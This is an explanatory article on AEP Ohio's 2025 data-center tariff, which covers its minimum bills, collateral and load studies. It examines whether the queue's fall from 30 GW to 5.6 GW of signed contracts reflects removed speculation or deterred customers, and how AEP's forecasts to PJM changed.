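# AEP Ohio's data-center queue and its fall from 30 GW to 13 GW after the 2025 tariff

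## What the data-center queue was and what the 2025 tariff requires

AEP Ohio, the electric utility that owns the wires in much of central and southern Ohio, keeps a queue of requests for power from data-center projects. In 2024 the requests totaled about 30 gigawatts (GW). In 2025 a new tariff required applicants to pay for an engineering study and accept a minimum bill, and the requests fell to 13 GW. By February 2026 customers had signed contracts for only 5.6 GW of that.

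A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Both measure the rate at which a customer uses energy, so a data center that draws 100 MW for an hour uses 100 megawatt-hours. Utilities have to size their lines for peak demand, the highest rate their customers reach together. AEP Ohio's peak in 2023 was 9,388 MW, according to the state regulator's order on the new terms, which Walmart (2025) filed as an exhibit in a Florida rate case. The 2024 requests totaled more than three times that peak, and the 13 GW that remained in 2025 was still almost 40% above it.

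AEP Ohio, legally the Ohio Power Company, is a unit of American Electric Power that serves 1.5 million customers in 61 counties (AEP Ohio, 2025). It delivers electricity but owns no power plants. Customers buy their electricity from a supplier they choose or, if they choose none, through auctions the utility holds. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), the state regulator, approves the utility's prices and conditions of service, which together make up its tariff. PJM, which operates the regional grid that includes Ohio, forecasts demand and uses the forecast to plan transmission lines and run auctions for generating capacity.

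### From an open queue to a tariff

Central Ohio has no power plants under PJM's control, so it imports its electricity over 765-kilovolt transmission lines. Data centers there drew about 100 MW in 2020 and 600 MW in 2024, according to testimony reported in Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. AEP Ohio had also signed contracts that would add 4,400 MW by 2030, 4,000 MW of it for data centers. The area's entire peak demand was about 4,000 MW. The utility's planners concluded that further demand would overload lines and cause voltage problems. In March 2023 AEP Ohio declared a moratorium on new agreements with data centers in central Ohio until it knew what new lines they would need.

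Newcomers could still join the queue. AEP Ohio (2025) explained in a letter to applicants that it ordered the queue by when each applicant had first contacted it about a project. Applicants signed nothing, so a place in the queue showed interest but did not commit them to build.

Even a signed contract could be a fairly weak commitment from a large customer. Schedule GS, the general tariff for businesses, allows an initial term as short as one year. AEP Ohio also told the PUCO that under the general terms, data centers had an incentive to sign up for more power than they needed, while the utility had to keep the full contracted amount available.

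In May 2024 AEP Ohio asked the PUCO for separate data-center terms. It said more than 50 customers had requested over 30,000 MW at about 90 sites. Its opening proposal would have made these customers pay for 90 to 95% of their projected demand for ten years, according to RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*. Sidecat, a Meta company, objected that the utility had shown little beyond vague expressions of interest. AEP Ohio conceded that the unsigned 30,000 MW was not certain to appear, and said the point of the case was to find out how much of it would. In one passage of their order, the commissioners wrote of more than 30,000 MW joining the grid by 2030 without mentioning this uncertainty.

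The parties then split between two settlements. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) listed the signers of each in *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025). On October 10, 2024, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Data Services, Sidecat and the Data Center Coalition (a trade group) filed one with Constellation Energy, Enchanted Rock, Interstate Gas Supply, One Power, the Retail Energy Supply Association, the Ohio Blockchain Council, the Ohio Energy Leadership Council and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association Energy Group. On October 23, AEP Ohio filed the other with Walmart, the Ohio Energy Group, Ohio Partners for Affordable Energy, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel and the PUCO's staff.

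Both settlements contained minimum bills, long contracts and a paid study. The data-center companies wanted the terms to cover new loads above 50 MW in any industry, but only where AEP Ohio could prove that transmission capacity was short. They proposed a flat $10,000 study fee and would have let applicants wait until the contract stage to show that they controlled their land. AEP Ohio's version applied only to data centers of 25 MW or more and required applicants to show land control before the study.

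The companies' strongest argument was a calculation by the Data Center Coalition's witness. He estimated that if 6,407 MW of new data centers paid a 60% minimum for eight years, the revenue would have a present value of about $2.1 billion, compared with $1.2 billion for the new high-voltage line. AEP Ohio replied that he had included only one line when three might be necessary, and had held transmission rates constant for up to 15 years. His calculation therefore showed that a lower minimum could pay for one line, but it did not include the cost of serving the whole queue.

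The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio adopted AEP Ohio's settlement 5–0 on July 9, 2025, according to its minutes (2025). The commissioners reasoned that AEP Ohio's other customers would pay for lines built for data centers that never came or were smaller than promised. They also accepted that a slump in one industry could idle many data centers at once. Their only change to the settlement let a customer's financial sponsor meet the collateral rules if the sponsor co-signed the contract. In *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association called the result discriminatory and said it was considering an appeal.

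### Four steps from request to contract

The Data Center Tariff, or Schedule DCT, took effect on July 23, 2025, and the moratorium ended with it. The tariff applies to new data centers above 25 MW and to existing ones that expand by more than 25 MW. Customers that had already signed a letter of agreement or a service contract kept their old terms.

Applicants in the central Ohio queue first had 45 days, until September 8, to request a load study, the engineering study of what the grid needs before a project can connect. Those that missed the deadline lost their place. Each applicant had to own, lease or hold an option on a specific site, and to state its final load and how quickly it would reach it. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets the fee at $10,000 for projects below 50 MW, $50,000 for those below 100 MW, and $100,000 for anything larger. The fee is small for a serious developer (Amazon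 Web Services invested $10.3 billion in Ohio between 2015 and 2023), so the land requirement and the prospect of the contract probably mattered more.

AEP Ohio then had to make reasonable efforts to finish each study within 45 days, or 60 if the project needed new regional lines. Its engineers simulated the failure of each line and transformer, singly and in sequence, with the new data centers connected, and looked for overloads and voltage drops. Every project needed regional upgrades. The utility reported on November 7 that it could serve none of them before about the end of 2031.

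AEP Ohio then offered each applicant two contracts. The first, a letter of agreement (LOA) of a kind the utility had long used, requires the customer to repay all of AEP Ohio's costs of connecting the site if the customer cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, before power flows. This obligation ends once the connection is complete. The second, the electric service agreement (ESA), sets the contract capacity, which is the maximum power the customer reserves, and commits the customer to minimum charges for years.

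Finally, applicants had 60 days to sign both contracts. AEP Ohio expected to send them out about two weeks after its November letter, which put the deadline in the second half of January 2026. Applicants who missed the deadline lost their place and would have to start again. Once a customer signs, AEP Ohio reports the customer's planned load to PJM.

The customer's large financial commitments begin when it signs the electric service agreement (ESA). The agreement lasts up to 12 years, made up of a ramp-up period of up to four years and eight years after that. Within 30 days of signing, the customer must put up collateral equal to half of all the minimum charges for the full term, as cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a financially strong parent company. It is exempt only if it has credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and holds cash worth more than ten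 times the collateral. A well-funded technology company can meet both conditions, but a developer that hopes to find a tenant later often will not.

A customer may terminate its contract only after the fifth year following the ramp-up, and must then pay an exit fee equal to three more years of minimum charges. At constant rates, a customer that leaves at the first opportunity therefore pays eight years of minimum charges after the ramp-up, the same as one that stays to the end of the term. A customer can instead ask AEP Ohio to reassign up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center, if the transfer is technically feasible and leaves no stranded costs with other customers.

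### How the minimum demand works

Each month AEP Ohio bills a customer on its billing demand, normally its highest average draw over any half hour. The minimum demand is a floor under that number. For a contract capacity of *C* megawatts, the version of Schedule DCT in the tariff book of AEP Ohio (2026) sets it as follows:

- from 25 to 75 MW: 15 + 0.85 × (*C* − 25)
- above 75 MW: 57.5 + (*C* − 75), but never more than 0.85 × *C*

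At 100 MW the formula gives 57.5 + 25, or 82.5 MW, which is just under the 85% cap. At 200 MW the cap lowers the minimum from 182.5 MW to 170 MW. The two rules give the same result at about 117 MW, where *C* − 17.5 equals 0.85 × *C*, and every larger contract has a minimum of exactly 85%.

| Contract capacity | Minimum demand | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 36.25 MW | 72.5% |
| 75 MW | 57.5 MW | 76.7% |
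| 100 MW | 82.5 MW | 82.5% |
| 117 MW | about 99.5 MW | 85% |
| 200 MW | 170 MW | 85% |

Companies cannot get the scale's more lenient terms by splitting a project, because AEP Ohio adds together the new loads of affiliated firms. Billing demand also may not fall below 85% of the customer's highest billing demand in the previous 11 months.

If a customer reserves a contract capacity of 200 MW and never draws more than 100 MW, AEP Ohio bills it for 170 MW, or 85% of that capacity, every month after the ramp-up. During a four-year ramp-up, the minimum is 85% of a smaller amount, which starts at 50% of contract capacity and rises to 65%, 80% and 90%. The same customer would pay for its actual 100 MW in the first year, when the minimum is 85 MW, and then for 110.5, 136 and 153 MW. If a customer never starts using power, AEP Ohio bills it for its full contract capacity throughout the initial term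 unless the two sides agree otherwise.

The cost of those megawatts depends on which charges the floor covers, and public descriptions have been imprecise about this. AEP Ohio said in a July 2025 news release that large data centers would pay for at least 85% of the energy they subscribed to use, but Schedule DCT is narrower. Its minimum monthly charge consists of a fixed customer charge, a distribution charge per kilowatt of billing demand, and the riders, which are surcharges that the PUCO has approved for particular costs. The biggest data centers connect at transmission voltage and pay no distribution demand charge, so for them the floor applies through the riders, mainly the one that passes on the cost of the transmission grid. Customers buy the electricity itself separately. Our 200 MW customer thus pays for wires as if it drew 170 MW, while its generation bill depends on its actual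 use and its deal with a supplier.

The per-unit rates in the 2025 settlement were the same as under Schedule GS, so a data center that used all the capacity it had reserved would have paid no more than before. The added cost falls on data centers that reserve more than they use. The 2026 tariff book also adds a supplemental charge of $20,000 for new data centers at transmission voltage, which is small at this scale.

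How much it adds depends on the old minimum, and accounts of that differ. The law firm Vorys gave 65% of contract capacity in *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio's Data Center*. The tariff book supports 60%, the figure in both Schedule GS and the clause of Schedule DCT that covers data centers with contracts from before the new terms. Both clauses date from 2026 in their present form, but the PUCO's order also supports 60%, since the commissioners described the new scale as a gradual increase that starts there. At a 60% minimum, AEP Ohio would have billed the customer that reserved 200 MW and used 100 MW for about 120 MW, where it now bills for 170 MW.

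## Why the requests fell: speculation removed or customers deterred

AEP Ohio says applicants without firm plans dropped out once a place in the queue cost them something. Zach Miller, its director of economic development and data center integration, calls them "tire kickers", as Tomich reported in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (2026). In a press release quoted in the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), the company said that "more speculative or uncertain data center projects did not sign contracts" and that the tariff had filtered them out as designed. Critics reply that real customers read the terms and went elsewhere. Either explanation would account for a shorter queue, so testing them requires looking beyond the totals to who dropped out, when, and what staying would have cost.

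### The count from 30 GW to 5.6 GW

By the study deadline of September 8, 2025, applicants had paid for studies of 36 sites with a combined load of 13,022.7 MW, according to AEP Ohio's later letter to them (2025). *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a presentation by the parent company, AEP, to a PJM forecasting committee, included the rounded figure and was public by September 16. AEP Ohio also updated the PUCO that month, according to S&P Global's *Data center grid-power demand to rise 22% in 2025* (2025).

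The press had reported the drop in data-center requests by October 1, when *AEP Ohio Says It's Slashing Its Data Center Pipeline*, a post on the industry forum Energy Central, responded to an article about it. A day later, Industrial Info Resources' *New Ohio Rules Help Rein in Power Demand* (2025) credited Biz Journals with reporting the drop from 30 GW to 13 GW. AEP Ohio warned at the time that the 13 GW figure might fall further once it presented binding contracts.

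On February 12, 2026, AEP Ohio told the PUCO that data centers had signed electric service agreements for 5,642 MW under the new tariff, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

| | Central Ohio | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested, 2024 | unclear | unclear | over 30,000 MW |
| Paid for a study by September 8, 2025 | 9,807.7 MW (32 sites) | 3,215 MW (4 sites) | 13,022.7 MW (36 sites) |
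| Signed by February 12, 2026 | 4,842 MW | 800 MW | 5,642 MW |
| Signed, as a share of load studied | 49% | 25% | 43% |

About 43% of the requested power remained after the study deadline, and about 43% of that remained after the signing deadline, leaving 19% of the original 30,000 MW.

AEP Ohio had also signed contracts for 12,219 MW of data centers before the tariff, which brings the total to 17,861 MW, nearly twice the utility's peak demand in 2023. The load under contract therefore grew by 46% while the queue shrank by four fifths, and it has grown since. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reported a 10.4 GW data center among AEP's Ohio contracts. Comparing 30 GW with 5.6 GW therefore overstates any loss of interest, because it compares the load companies had asked about with the load they had committed to pay for.

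The 30,000 MW figure is also the least firm in the series. In May 2024 the trade publication Utility Dive described it as inquiries from companies considering data centers. Columbus Business First counted at least 50 stalled projects, "mostly data centers", so a few of the requests may have come from other industries.

It is also unclear which area the 30 GW figure covers. AEP Ohio created the queue because of its moratorium in central Ohio. According to Vorys, the company said the moratorium was meant to give planners time to study the 30,000 MW, which suggests that the whole amount was in central Ohio. Industrial Info Resources, however, described the 30 GW as inquiries for AEP Ohio's entire territory. If the figure was for central Ohio alone, the comparable number after the study deadline is 9,807.7 MW, because the other 3,215 MW was elsewhere. In that case, only 33% would have remained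 after the deadline, and 16% would have reached a signed contract.

AEP's September presentation put the total queue at 38 GW under the label "Ohio Queue", but the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Inflated Ohio Utility Load Forecasts Drive Electric Prices Higher* (2026) took that figure to cover all the PJM states where AEP operates. The 13.0 GW left after the tariff is 34% of 38 GW. The drop at the study deadline was thus probably somewhat larger than the headline figures imply. However, if the 30 GW included sites outside central Ohio, some of the missing projects may have signed on the old terms, since the moratorium did not apply there.

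### The argument that the terms drove customers away

In *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge*, written for the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, Prabhakar (2025) argues that the tariff repels the customers Ohio should want. (The cover is dated March 2025, but the text discusses events up to February 2026.) He starts from a rule, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, that a utility distorts its customers' choices least if it recovers most of its fixed costs from those who respond least to price. Households rarely move because of an electric bill, whereas a developer can choose between Ohio, Indiana and Virginia for the best terms. AEP Ohio put its highest minimum charges, for up to 12 years, on the customers most able to leave. Prabhakar expects those customers to leave or never arrive, after which households would pay more of the cost of the grid.

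The moratorium strengthens the argument that customers were deterred. It lasted 28 months, and AEP Ohio imposed it without the PUCO's prior approval. A developer that needed power in central Ohio had no other utility, so it could wait for new terms or build in another territory. The collateral rule could also exclude a serious project, such as one whose developer has a site and a likely tenant but no wealthy parent company to back it.

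The Data Center Coalition had predicted harm from the start. Its attorneys told the PUCO that AEP Ohio's original proposal threatened data centers' "viability", according to OK Energy Today's *PSO parent's proposal focuses on financial risk of power-hungry data centers* (2024). After the July 2025 order, the coalition's director of energy policy, Lucas Fykes, called it "a stark departure from solutions enacted in other key data center markets". The reporter asked which solutions Fykes meant but had not received an answer when the story ran, according to WYSU's *Coalition 'disappointed' in new regulations for data centers within AEP Ohio's territory* (2025).

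Prabhakar's example, Indiana, gives his argument little support. Regulators there approved an 80% minimum for Indiana Michigan Power, another AEP company, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services signed settlement agreements for large projects in its territory. A customer with a 200 MW contract would pay for at least 160 MW in Indiana and 170 MW in Ohio, a gap that seems too small to decide where a company builds. The Indiana order also dates from February 2025, five months before the PUCO's, so the finished Ohio tariff cannot have driven those companies to Indiana, though the moratorium might have. The Indiana case does show that large technology companies will accept a high minimum bill.

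He also argues that the tariff pushes data centers to generate their own power. He puts the cost of electricity at roughly $39 to $56 per megawatt-hour from large combined-cycle gas plants and $67 to $112 from smaller on-site turbines. Grid power is ordinarily cheaper, but he believes the minimum bill and long contract raise its effective cost enough to shrink or eliminate the difference. This is mistaken for a data center that uses the power it reserves, because the tariff didn't change its rates per unit. The argument is stronger for a company that doubts it will fill its building.

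Speed is a better reason to leave the grid. Prabhakar contrasts 12 to 18 months for an on-site turbine with four to five years for a grid connection. He took the second figure from a study of power plants, which wait in a separate queue from data centers. AEP Ohio's own dates turned out to mean a longer wait than that.

### The dates in the November 2025 letter

Applicants learned those dates on November 7, before they received their contracts. The utility's planners had assumed that PJM would approve a 765-kilovolt line from the Greentown substation in Indiana to the Melissa substation in central Ohio. Transource, which AEP mostly owns, had proposed it for about the fourth quarter of 2031. Until that line or an equivalent was running, AEP Ohio could not reliably serve any of the 13,022.7 MW.

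The line would be enough for the earliest 5,454.5 MW in the central Ohio queue and the 3,215 MW outside central Ohio, if AEP Ohio also finished a list of smaller upgrades. The other 4,353.2 MW, from applicants further back in the central Ohio queue, needed another regional project. AEP Ohio wrote 2033 into these applicants' contracts but told them the year was only a planning estimate.

PJM would not invite proposals for the extra project until AEP Ohio had formally submitted these later applicants' load, and AEP Ohio would not submit it until they had signed. They therefore had to commit to years of minimum charges before anyone had chosen the line their connection depended on. The letter also warned that AEP Ohio had assumed in the study that electricity would be available, without checking whether PJM would have enough power plants.

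A customer that signed in January 2026 and did not qualify for the credit exemption had to post its collateral by about February, more than five and a half years before it could expect any power. Its minimum charges would last through a four-year ramp-up and eight more years, until about 2043, or 2045 if service started in 2033. The service contract begins only when AEP Ohio can deliver power, and if the lines are late, the customer may ask the PUCO to adjust the term. This is still a long commitment for an industry that replaces its computers every few years.

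Applicants also had to decide before they knew which line PJM would pick. PJM made its choice on February 16, 2026, four days after AEP Ohio reported the signed total. It selected a joint Transource and FirstEnergy project with about 300 miles of new 765-kilovolt line, which AEP (2026) announced without a completion date.

New Project Media's account of the February filing gives the signed projects in-service dates "by 2030", which contradicts the November letter. AEP's September presentation also showed the new load starting in 2031 and growing through 2035, and the Marietta Times reported that the company expects all of the nearly 18,000 MW to be online by 2035. The later dates are more credible because AEP Ohio had told all of these applicants that it could not serve them before the new line was built.

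### Who left at the study deadline

To keep its place in the queue past September 8, an applicant had to pay a fee of up to $100,000 and prove that it controlled a site. According to the published totals, about 54 sites with 17,000 MW dropped out, an average of about 314 MW each. For a project of that size, the maximum fee comes to about $320 per megawatt. A developer with land and financing would be unlikely to give up its place to save that amount, especially since it would learn from the study when it could have power.

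The land requirement was probably harder to meet, since a developer that had only inquired about power might have no site to show. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies accepted AEP Ohio's explanation, writing in October 2025 that the tariff was removing duplicate or speculative requests.

Applicants already knew the contract terms when they decided whether to buy a study, because the settlement had been public since October 2024 and the PUCO had approved it two months before the deadline. A company certain that it would never accept a 12-year contract had no reason to buy a study, even if its project was real, but one that merely had doubts had good reason to pay and find out more. Many evidently did, since applicants with 7,381 MW bought studies and then signed nothing. At this stage, the tariff therefore probably deterred only developers who had already decided against the contract.

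Some requests may also have been out of date. A place in the queue had been free, so a company that asked for power in 2023 and built in another state in 2024 had no reason to tell AEP Ohio, and its request would have stayed in the 30,000 MW until September 2025. Such a project was never speculative. Ohio lost it to the moratorium and the underlying shortage of transmission, and the tariff only removed it from the queue. The low cost of staying in the queue suggests that weak projects are the main explanation for this drop, but AEP Ohio has not shown how many of the missing requests were weak rather than outdated. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains that AEP has never indicated why the rest of the queue asked for no study.

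### Who left at the signing deadline

The remaining applicants faced contracts with minimum charges, collateral requirements and an exit fee, and a wait of six years or more for power. A developer might have declined because it had no tenant or could not raise the collateral. A company with a tenant and plenty of money might have declined because it needed power in 2028. AEP Ohio's total does not distinguish between these reasons, so it does not show how much of the 7,381 MW lost at this stage was speculation and how much was deterred demand. The company's phrase "speculative or uncertain" covers nearly all of these cases, since even a sound project becomes uncertain if its power may not arrive until 2033.

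The regional figures give partial evidence of why the requests fell. Applicants in central Ohio signed for 49% of the load they had asked AEP Ohio to study, while those elsewhere signed for 25%. Everyone faced the same tariff, so its terms alone do not explain the difference. The wait does not explain it either, because all of the projects outside central Ohio had the 2031 date, while nearly half of the central Ohio load had 2033. If delay had been decisive, the outside projects should have signed for a larger share.

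Location may explain the difference. AEP Ohio (2024) told the PUCO that large data centers had come to central Ohio for reliable service, fiber connections, water and a choice of electricity suppliers. Companies already established there had more reason to wait. But the outside group had only four sites, averaging about 800 MW each, and the group signed for exactly 800 MW. A single developer's decision could have changed the rate by 25 percentage points, so the comparison is weak evidence.

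A breakdown within central Ohio would be more useful, because applicants there faced the same terms but different start dates depending on their place in the queue. The 4,842 MW of signed load would fit within the 5,454.5 MW at the front of the queue, which AEP Ohio had planned to serve from 2031. If all the signed load came from that group, 89% of the load at the front signed and none of the load behind it did, which would strongly suggest that the wait drove applicants away. If the signers were spread evenly through the queue, the wait mattered little. The February totals separate central Ohio from the rest of the territory but don't break down its load by start date. AEP Ohio had also told applicants that those further back might move up if others declined, so some may have signed in the hope of an earlier start.

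### Projects that can be named

Knowing which companies withdrew would help explain the drop more than the totals do, but few names are public. The clearest case is Microsoft, which confirmed in April 2025 that it was halting early-stage projects worth $1 billion in Licking County, outside Columbus. Fortune (2025) linked the decision to doubts about how much computing power AI would need and did not mention the tariff, which the PUCO had yet to approve. Microsoft planned to keep two of the three sites as farmland. Because it owned the land, it would have passed AEP Ohio's test of land control, which suggests that the test shows whether applicants are able to build but not whether they will.

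Also before the tariff, other companies stayed in Ohio but found power outside the queue because of the wait for transmission. Amazon Web Services and the data-center operator Cologix arranged for on-site fuel cells through AEP Ohio, which expected to need 7 to 10 years to build enough transmission for the full demand, WYSU reported in February 2025. Both companies kept their existing grid contracts and wanted the fuel cells for growth beyond them.

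Gas plants may be absorbing larger amounts of demand. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association counted more than 1.8 GW of gas-fired generation planned to supply Ohio data centers directly, much of it in AEP Ohio's territory. A 2026 presentation by the chair of the PUCO lists an 800 MW plant at Ashville and a 1,300 MW plant at Millersport, both "behind the meter", meaning they would serve a customer on its own side of the utility's meter. A data center supplied this way may drop out of the queue while staying in Ohio and using just as much electricity. Prabhakar blames the tariff for the trend, but it had already begun with the fuel-cell projects, while the old terms still applied.

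There is a plausible reason for developers to file duplicate requests, but no public example of one. The manufacturers' group points out that a developer can ask several utilities about a single data center to compare prices and dates, and that each utility may then plan for the whole load. Its report does not identify a project that did this in Ohio, and Prabhakar does not identify one that left because of the tariff. In October 2025, PJM suggested requiring utilities to ask large customers whether their requests were duplicates. The manufacturers' group criticized this method because it depends on customers answering honestly.

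## Whether AEP Ohio's forecast fell at all

Both explanations assume the drop was real, which the Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes. Its president, Ryan Augsburger, called the 30 GW figure a "speculative claim to the media" that AEP had never used for planning, according to the Marietta Times. The association says the forecast that matters is the one AEP sends to PJM, and that AEP used the new tariff to raise it. Press reports have confused that forecast with customers' requests. In February 2026, for example, Utility Dive wrote that AEP Ohio had cut its "large load forecast" from 30 GW to 13 GW, although both figures were totals of those requests.

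PJM's forecasting model uses weather, the economy and the efficiency of equipment, so it can easily miss a few enormous new customers. Each July, PJM asks utilities for large load adjustments, which are additions to the forecast for such customers. Utilities reply by early September, PJM reviews the requests in the autumn, and it publishes the forecast in January (Mooney, 2026, *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*). AEP makes one request for all its utilities in the region, with a separate line for AEP Ohio.

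### The 2024 and 2025 submissions

AEP made one of these requests before the PUCO approved the tariff and one after. Both times it started with the Ohio queue, kept the projects that passed a test of how serious they were, and multiplied their load by a minimum-demand percentage. AEP's *2024 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2024) and its September 2025 presentation describe the steps.

| | October 2024 | September 2025 |
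|---|---|---|
| Queue | 35 GW | 38 GW |
| Test | land control | paid study |
| Load that passed | 11.2 GW | 13.0 GW |
| Multiplier | 60% | 85% |
| Unsigned load in the forecast | 6.7 GW | 11.1 GW |

The unsigned load in AEP's forecast grew by about two thirds, while the public queue figure fell by more than half. Augsburger is right that 30,000 MW was never the planning forecast, since AEP left four fifths of its queue out of the forecast it gave PJM in 2024.

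AEP Ohio's full request also included customers with signed contracts and a few hundred megawatts of industry. It changed unevenly from one year to the next:

| Cumulative addition by | Requested in 2024 | Requested in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2,726 MW | 2,273 MW | −453 MW |
| 2027 | 3,423 MW | 3,526 MW | +103 MW |
| 2028 | 3,969 MW | 4,724 MW | +755 MW |
| 2029 | 4,443 MW | 6,338 MW | +1,895 MW |
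| 2030 | 11,421 MW | 7,615 MW | −3,806 MW |
| Eventual total | not listed | 22,272 MW | |

The forecast for 2030 fell by a third, mostly because AEP moved load to later years. In 2024 AEP could not tell when its unsigned customers would get power, so it assigned all 6.7 GW of their load to 2030, and PJM's staff asked it to spread the load over three years. In 2025 AEP moved the unsigned load to 2031–2035. Excluding unsigned load, the addition for 2030 rose from about 4.7 GW to 7.6 GW. The eventual total in the 2025 forecast, 22,272 MW, was almost double the largest figure AEP had requested for AEP Ohio a year earlier.

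### Why AEP counted load without contracts

AEP explained in a written summary of the 2024 request that it could not sign contracts in areas where the grid was full, and that without signed contracts it could not add the capacity to serve those customers. AEP called this a "circular reference". It hoped to get PJM to plan the necessary lines by counting customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign.

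This was a reasonable argument in 2024, because high-voltage lines take years to build and a plan based only on signed contracts would have left out customers whom AEP Ohio was refusing to sign. The tariff weakened it, because customers could then commit before the capacity existed and AEP no longer had to guess which ones would. In November 2025 AEP Ohio prepared to offer contracts for power it could not deliver until 2031 or later, and customers signed for 5,642 MW.

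AEP also applied its own rule inconsistently. In the 2025 presentation, it wrote that every addition to the forecast must have a signed letter of agreement or electric service agreement, but on the next slide it added the 13.0 GW of studied projects, none of which had yet been offered either contract.

The 2024 summary also defends the forecast by arguing that the queue was so large that new projects could replace any that failed. At the time, AEP had nearly 24 GW of requests beyond the 11.2 GW it counted. The tariff removed most of those extra requests. New customers could still apply, but AEP could no longer rely on a long list of existing requests.

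### The association's 3.3 GW claim

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association calculated how much the new percentage added to AEP's forecast. Multiplying 13 GW by 85% gives 11.1 GW, while the old 60% gives 7.8 GW, a difference of 3.3 GW. The change raises the forecast for any single data center by about 42% and accounts for roughly three quarters of the increase in unsigned load between the two submissions. The rest came from more load passing AEP's test.

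The association correctly objects that the minimum demand is a billing rule and does not predict use. A customer that pays for 170 MW of wires but draws 100 MW adds only 100 MW to the grid's load. However, the old 60% was also a billing rule, so the 3.3 GW shows how much AEP's assumption changed, not how wrong the new one was. PJM normally assumes that a data center will use 70% of its final capacity. On that assumption, the 13.0 GW would have added 9.1 GW, about 2 GW less than AEP claimed.

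The percentage should also rise because a higher minimum makes unused capacity more expensive, which gives customers a reason to reserve less and use a larger share of what they reserve. But this reasoning doesn't support 85% in particular.

To support a high percentage, AEP cited its data centers' load factors, which averaged above 80% and reached 95% for the largest. A load factor is average use divided by peak use, so it doesn't measure how much of its contract capacity a customer uses at its peak. Suppose a data center reserves 200 MW, peaks at 120 MW and averages 102 MW. Its load factor is 85%, but its peak is only 60% of its contract capacity. A data center with a high load factor will probably be running near its own peak when the whole grid peaks, which matters to PJM. But choosing between 60% and 85% would require comparing the metered peaks of existing data centers with their contract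 capacities.

The association's complaint about dropouts is more serious. A developer can decline the contracts after seeing the study, fail to provide collateral after signing, or open a data center that runs below its planned load for years. AEP allowed for none of this and multiplied the full 13.0 GW by 85%, as if every applicant that had paid for a study would build. The association also found no sign that AEP had subtracted the power some Ohio data centers plan to generate on site.

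The contracts signed by February 2026 make it possible to compare the two problems:

| Load counted | At 60% | At 70% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,022.7 MW studied | 7,814 MW | 9,116 MW | 11,069 MW |
| 5,642 MW signed | 3,385 MW | 3,949 MW | 4,796 MW |

Counting only signed customers lowers AEP's figure by about 6.3 GW, nearly twice the effect of going back to 60%. AEP could not have known in September 2025 how many applicants would sign, since none had seen a contract. But it could have assumed that some would not, especially since the tariff was meant to identify serious customers.

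### What PJM accepted

The association says that PJM largely accepts what utilities submit. PJM became stricter in its January 2026 forecast, after complaints about uneven methods. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), the state's consumer advocate, had told PJM that utilities used "widely varying standards" to decide which data centers to include.

*Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) describes the new review. PJM classed a project as firm if it had an electric service obligation or a construction commitment. PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026) defines an electric service obligation as a customer's binding commitment to build and use the service, and a construction commitment as a utility's obligation to build the necessary grid facilities. Everything else was non-firm, including AEP projects with only a letter of agreement.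 Only firm projects could affect PJM's capacity auctions. PJM also assumed that a data center would take at least three years to reach full load, and it compared the total with national projections.

For several utilities, including Dayton's in western Ohio, PJM removed all non-firm load before 2030, halved the later load and then reduced it further to fit the national projections. For AEP, PJM only stretched out the timing of the non-firm load and accepted the total, because it found that AEP had already cut it by more than 50% from the volume of requests it was receiving. PJM also let AEP assume more than 70% use, based on historical data. It left out AEP's industrial projects because its economic data already covered that growth.

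PJM's reason for accepting the total complicates Augsburger's claim that the headline queue had no part in planning. PJM found a cut of more than half, but AEP's 11.1 GW was only 15% below the 13.0 GW of studied projects. It was 71% below the 38 GW queue, so PJM must have been comparing it with something closer to the whole queue. The queue's size apparently made the forecast look cautious, even though the queue was not itself the forecast.

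PJM's usual method would have come much closer than AEP's forecast to what customers signed. Taking 70% of 13.0 GW and halving it gives about 4.6 GW, before any adjustment to national projections. The signed contracts come to 4.8 GW at AEP's 85%, or 3.9 GW at 70%. One case is not enough to show that halving is the right rule.

PJM (2026) lowered its region-wide forecast of summer peak demand from the previous year's by 4,414 MW for 2028 and by 1,630 MW for 2031. It attributed the near-term reductions to new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy as well as to large loads. But Mooney reported that the forecast for 2040 rose by about 18,600 MW. AEP's request had changed similarly, with less load in 2030 and much more afterward.

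### Who pays for a high forecast

The association is mainly concerned that other customers pay when a utility overestimates demand. It argues that utilities earn money by building infrastructure, so they have a reason to forecast high and little to lose if they are wrong. A higher forecast also makes PJM buy more generating capacity, which can raise the price for everyone. The association cites $21.3 billion in capacity charges over three auctions as evidence of the cost.

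That figure comes from Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. In January 2026 it estimated that 45% of the three auctions' $47.2 billion cost resulted from forecast data centers beyond those already running, as Utility Dive reported. The firm's later figures are consistent with this. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), from July, attributes $29.4 billion over four auctions to all data centers, built and unbuilt. Of that, $6.3 billion came from the newest auction, which leaves $23.1 billion for the first three. The association's report gives $1.8 billion for data centers already built, which adds up to the same total when combined with the $21.3 billion.

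The estimate is good evidence that expected data centers have made capacity more expensive, but it provides little evidence of whether AEP exaggerated. It covers every utility in a region of about 67 million people, and it counts all unbuilt data centers, including those that companies will finish on schedule, so even accurate forecasts can raise capacity prices.

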